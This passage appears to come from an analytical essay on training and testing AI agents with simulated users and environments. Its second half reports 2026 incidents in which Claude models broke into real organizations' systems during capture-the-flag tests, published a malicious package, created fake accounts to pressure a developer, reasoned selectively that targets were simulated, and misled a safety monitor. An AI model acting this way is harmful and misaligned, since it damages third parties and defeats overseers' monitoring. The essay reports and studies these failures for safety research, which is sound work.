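When the customer's judgment and the reward disagree, either could be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has refunded the wrong item, much as shoppers rated an assistant highly before they learned what they had bought. A customer may also be unhappy when the agent correctly refuses a request. The reward was 1, meaning success, in 81 percent of the conversations where people said that company policy had prevented success. τ-bench also has known faults in its tasks and rewards. Replacing the simulated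 customer with a real one corrects the dynamics, but developers still have to decide what counts as success.

### Training on simulated users

Zhou and colleagues tested an agent that had already been trained, so their study shows that evaluating an agent with simulated users can give misleading results, but not that training on simulated users teaches it to behave badly. Testing the effect of training would require training agents on different simulated users and then having people use those agents.

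Suh and colleagues compared two simulated users by training a copy of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with each. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a user. The other was a version of the same model trained to imitate users from about 269,000 real conversations. Both copies of the assistant trained with the same learning algorithm and the same models scoring the conversations. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

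People preferred the assistant trained on role-play to the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained on imitated users to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time, and to the one trained on role-play 57.3 percent of the time. Training on role-play had raised the assistant's score with its own simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, so a developer who looked only at that score would have expected a large improvement.

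The two simulated users in this comparison differed in their opening messages as well as their replies. The role-playing model generated its own openings, while conversations with the imitated user began with a real person's message. Suh and colleagues used WildBench, an automatic test built from real requests, to separate the effect of the openings from that of the replies.

| Opening message | Later messages | Wins over the untrained assistant |
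|---|---|---|
| Invented | Role-played | 55.4% |
| Real | Role-played | 59.9% |
| Real | Role-played with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Real | Imitated from real users | 68.4% |

Correcting the start states helped, and correcting the dynamics helped more. WildBench may favour the imitated user somewhat, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations that the simulator learned from. However, the test with people also favoured the imitated user. A larger model helped for imitated users but made no significant difference for role-played ones.

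Qian and colleagues' agents did better with people than with a simulated user. The team trained the agents with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested them with GPT-4o. Then five doctoral students replaced GPT-4o in two guessing games. In one, where the agent asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of, the smaller agent's success rate rose from 61 percent with GPT-4o to 78 percent with the students, and the larger agent's rose from 56 to 78 percent. This was because GPT-4o gave brief answers such as "yes" or "maybe", while the students sometimes gave hints, even though they had been told not to reveal the answer.

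Simulated users can be too helpful or not helpful enough, depending on the task. The experiment doesn't show how much the training helped, because the students never played with an untrained agent.

Neither study found that training on simulated replies made an agent worse for people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, training on role-play helped little. The evidence of harm comes from cases where the simulated user also supplied the reward. The shopping assistant that led customers to buy unsuitable products was trained on immediate feedback from a language model. Suh and colleagues also cite work by Williams and coauthors in which models optimized for simulated feedback learned to manipulate and deceive. These cases give good reason to distrust simulated ratings, but they don't show whether unrealistic replies alone would have the same effect.

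### Errors that build up

Small errors matter more in long interactions, as in the simulation lemma. Li and colleagues report that text world models can predict a single step with about 99 percent accuracy in highly structured environments. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, a 50-step simulation would have about a 61 percent chance of being error-free.

The survey also cites a test in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75 percent of the time but rarely scored above 65 percent when judged on whole procedures. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that errors compound quickly. This is weak evidence because the two figures come from different tasks. A model that was right 75 percent of the time at each step would get through five steps without an error only 24 percent of the time.

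The evidence on simulated users is more direct. Suh and colleagues compared assistants trained on role-played users with assistants trained on imitated users. Both kinds of user had seen real opening messages. When they tested the assistants with the imitated user, the gap between the two groups widened with each turn.

Developers have tried several remedies:

- *Looking things up.* A model can consult tutorials before predicting what a computer will do. In one set of tests, this kept predictions useful for up to three steps.
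- *Returning to real data.* Some methods replace wrongly predicted states with real ones during training. Suh and colleagues suggest starting short simulated conversations partway through real ones. They warn that an assistant trained this way may not learn to ask questions that pay off only later, so the method reduces errors in the dynamics by shortening the horizon.
- *Rewarding useful predictions.* A predicted shopping page can be almost word-perfect and still omit the product that the agent needs. One method therefore trains the world model so that a reference agent would take the same next action on the predicted page as on the real one. A different agent might depend on other details.

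### Varied users as an uncertainty set

Training on randomly chosen personas is a form of domain randomization, so it optimizes an average rather than the worst case, even though simulating many kinds of user can look like a way to build an uncertainty set. In a direct comparison by Suh and colleagues, adding personas made no significant difference.

Personas can also move a simulator away from real behaviour. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. Over 50 tasks, polite phrases fell from 44 to 28 percent of its messages, closer to people's 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent. The simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

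Calibrating a simulator on human data seems more promising, but it produces one better model of users rather than a set of models. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their requirements halfway through. When tested on nine other simulated users, agents trained with it scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The lowest of the nine scores also rose, from 24.5 to 27.2, although nobody had trained for the worst case. Phan and colleagues did not test these agents with people.

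They also report that an agent's success rate on τ-bench is 63.6 percent with real users and between 82.4 and 84.4 percent when leading models simulate the users. They attribute all these figures to GPT-5.5 as the agent, but the 63.6 percent figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If it comes from that study, some of the increase may reflect a better agent.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to worst-case training. They deleted each sentence of a simulated user's replies with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Nearly every agent did worse as this probability rose, so training at 0.4 amounts to training for the worst case in that range.

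Training at p = 0.4 didn't help the larger agent with users of that kind. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, it succeeded with them 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.2 percent for an agent trained on complete replies. On a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, the figures were 74.8 and 74.6 percent. Mixing the three values of p, or raising p gradually during training, made no difference beyond the normal variation between runs.

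The training and test dynamics were the same in this experiment, so the difficulty must have been in learning from them. Bao and colleagues did better by having the agent note what it needed, what was missing and what it had already tried before each action. Their algorithm then compared the outcomes of different conversations from the same situation. This beat the standard algorithm in all twelve comparisons, by 1.2 to 16.6 points, although repeated runs of the same method could differ by about 6 points.

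Random deletions cover only one way in which users are difficult, and leave out customers who give up or get angry. Adding more simulators wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. On τ-bench, agents succeeded less often with models built specially to simulate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' poor grasp of the role-playing instructions. A set containing both these models and the overly helpful simulators would give success rates above and below the human figure, but might not include any simulator that behaves like a real customer.

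## Observed incidents: AI agents that took real systems for a simulation

In cybersecurity tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems while treating them as part of an exercise. The proxy environment in these tests was a written description. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, where breaking into a computer would harm nobody. This description was wrong about the transition dynamics, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

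The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which developers use to measure a model's hacking ability before release. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, called the flag, from another machine. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises, and it had a misunderstanding with Anthropic about internet access. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

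Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to unauthorized access at three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

### What the three models did

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company. When it made no progress against the fictional target, it found the real company online and took several hundred rows of data from a live database. It recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

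Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. It never revised this conclusion, even while looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which few human contestants would think was part of a game.

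The third model, an internal research model, lost its target partway through because the test environment shut machines down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognized the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

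In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic also saw some reason for optimism, because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

### Anthropic's reassessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reversed the first of these judgments and weakened the second. It attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

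Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime entered a third party's systems. The model assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise, and raised the possibility that they didn't in only 1 percent of its reasoning. It never described its surroundings as simulated. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, so the total is seven runs.

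To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1 percent of the time. The figures for the research model were 66 and 31 percent during the period when it was testing its surroundings.

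Two differences weaken this comparison. The copies saw the evidence without the preceding context, so they presumably hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would reasonably need more evidence to conclude that the internet was real. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the 1 percent figure includes only what the model wrote unprompted. A better test would show the copies the false statement along with each piece of evidence, to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of having a task to finish.

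The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is more informative. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88 percent of its answers. The figure was about 15 percent by action 250 of 1,881 and close to zero when the model published the package. Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated throughout, so a model that was weighing the evidence should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility.

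The model may not have been deceiving anyone. By then its context was full of its own remarks about a simulation, and it may just have been staying consistent with them. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the experimenters described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its environment as simulated in its reasoning, these tools indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, since the tools can produce false descriptions.

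### Correcting the false belief

Anthropic's resampling experiments are roughly like correcting the hospital robot's slip risk to see whether the robot changes its route. The experimenters returned to a chosen point in a transcript, edited what the model had just seen or written, and let it continue from there many times. When a rerun lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so the reruns harmed nobody.

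| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real, just before it settled on its plan | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but carried on about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
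| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | It engaged the target in 23% of reruns, nearly always only to read |
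| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn forbidding access | It never engaged the target |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It always stopped, compared with 5.5% of reruns without the statement |
| Research model | Permission to give up if the environment had failed | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

The three models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. Its error was about permission. When asked, it usually said that it was authorized to access the system, and its behaviour changed sharply when that belief changed. But it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns, and when the experimenters asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

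Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Signs that the internet was real made it far more likely to say that it was real, but no less likely to go ahead with the attack. It stopped only when it was told unambiguously that the internet was real. An agent that cared about the harm would stop on much weaker evidence. Suppose solving the exercise earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100. The attack is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below 1 percent. At one point, Mythos 5 put this chance at 5 percent. When the experimenters asked why it was still going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent at most, and added that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was harmless in itself.

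The research model's behaviour depended on whether it believed its surroundings were real, but it was biased toward the belief that let it continue. When the experimenters replayed the period in which it tested those surroundings, it concluded 75 percent of the time that they were simulated. When shown only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone but always went looking for simulated ones, so it still risked mistaking another real system for part of the exercise.

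These experiments have limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Each rerun starts partway through a transcript that already contains questionable actions, so the model may simply continue that behavior. Language models also did most of the grading.

### Was the description to blame?

On one reading, the models behaved much as anyone might if misled about their situation. They kept to their task, didn't hide what they were doing, and mostly stopped when someone told them plainly that a system was real or off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account from 31 August, accepts that the test setup contributed. Being told they had no internet access may have led the models to doubt that what they found online was real.

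The same document advises testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. Anthropic also advises testers to check that each exercise can be solved. Two of the four models had lost their targets, and at least one of those would have given up if allowed.

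The wrong description can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 behaved similarly without it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own capture-the-flag tests and deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to get a malicious change accepted into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure them. It referred to its targets as "personas".

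Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran that case for the institute with simulated responses (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and unconnected to the test. With all 16, the model attacked in every rerun, even though it usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

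These results look worse than Anthropic's, where one plain statement stopped the model from continuing by the same route. The position of the information may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while the institute's edits were in a summary that was soon further back in the context. Anthropic's reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns.

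Järviniemi and colleagues also counted how often models gave clearly invalid reasons for their conclusions about whether the person was real. Mythos 5 did so more than any other model they tested. For example, it saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI must be running the project, but a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. One would expect honest mistakes to go both ways, unless the model started with a strong expectation of being in a simulation.

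Training could easily have created that expectation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on these grounds, and the websites and applications in those episodes really were fake. A rule such as "this isn't real, so it does no harm" is then like "go right" in CoinRun, because following it never leads to the wrong result in training. This would make the fault partly one of start states. However, the behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic says it found no definite root cause.

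One piece of evidence does support the explanation from start states. Anthropic has built training tasks that can't be completed legitimately and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

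Differences between models also suggest that the description alone was not to blame. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, and recorded how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. The absolute rates mean little, because the program running the exercise was meant to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models took such actions, they had also described their surroundings as at least partly fake. They were right in this case, so a simulated test can't fully reproduce the original failure of mistaking a real system for a simulation.

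### Whether a mistaken belief is misalignment

Under Christiano's definition, a false belief doesn't make an AI less aligned. The definition fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, because correcting its belief about permission corrected most of its behaviour, although it was careless not to check. It doesn't fit Mythos 5, which usually carried on at the same rate after acknowledging that its target might be real, so a false belief can't excuse its behaviour.

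Under the broader definition by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, the attack was a mistake if the belief came from the prompt, and misalignment if training taught the model to explain away evidence. Both probably contributed, since the prompt supplied the false premise and training influenced how the model treated the evidence against it. The research model is perhaps the clearest example, because it tested the premise thoroughly and still usually reached the convenient conclusion.

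Correcting the prompt and closing off the internet would not be enough, because a model that reasons its way to a false belief can also mislead whoever is checking its reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses a language model to detect dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. When the experimenters removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

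In the case that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Claude models, by contrast, used a connection that was already open. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed another case, in which Irregular had accidentally given OpenAI's models internet access too and they had hacked a real target. That case may have involved the same false premise as the Claude incidents.

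### What seven runs can show

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which misled models attack real systems, because most of those runs may never have given a model any reason to leave its exercise. Calculating that rate would require the number of runs in which a model had a false description, reached the real internet and could have done harm there, which Anthropic hasn't published. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five when it was deliberately given internet access.

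Anthropic was also searching for harm, so it would not have counted a run as an incident if the model noticed that the internet was real and went back to its exercise. We therefore can't tell from the seven runs how often models behave well in this situation. The runs also aren't independent, because four came from the same exercise with the same company name, and all seven used environments from the same supplier.

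There are far too few runs to rank the models. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the research model had decided to stop, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original decision, which looked like a sign of progress in July, is weak evidence of it. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to reach even odds of stopping. If the chances were closely linked, it might never have stopped. The same caution applies to the incidents with Google's Gemini models reported in September 2026. Those models stopped when they recognized real companies, and Google denied that they were misaligned, but they might not stop the next time.

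The seven runs show that models can keep taking harmful actions against real systems for hours while describing them as part of an exercise, and that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe this could be. The explanations for this behavior depend on later experiments, which Anthropic ran on its own models. The institute's study of Mythos 5 is a partial check, but it concerns a different incident, and its researchers shared findings with Anthropic as they worked.

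METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. It had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment risks for METR, but it was based only on the company's August report.
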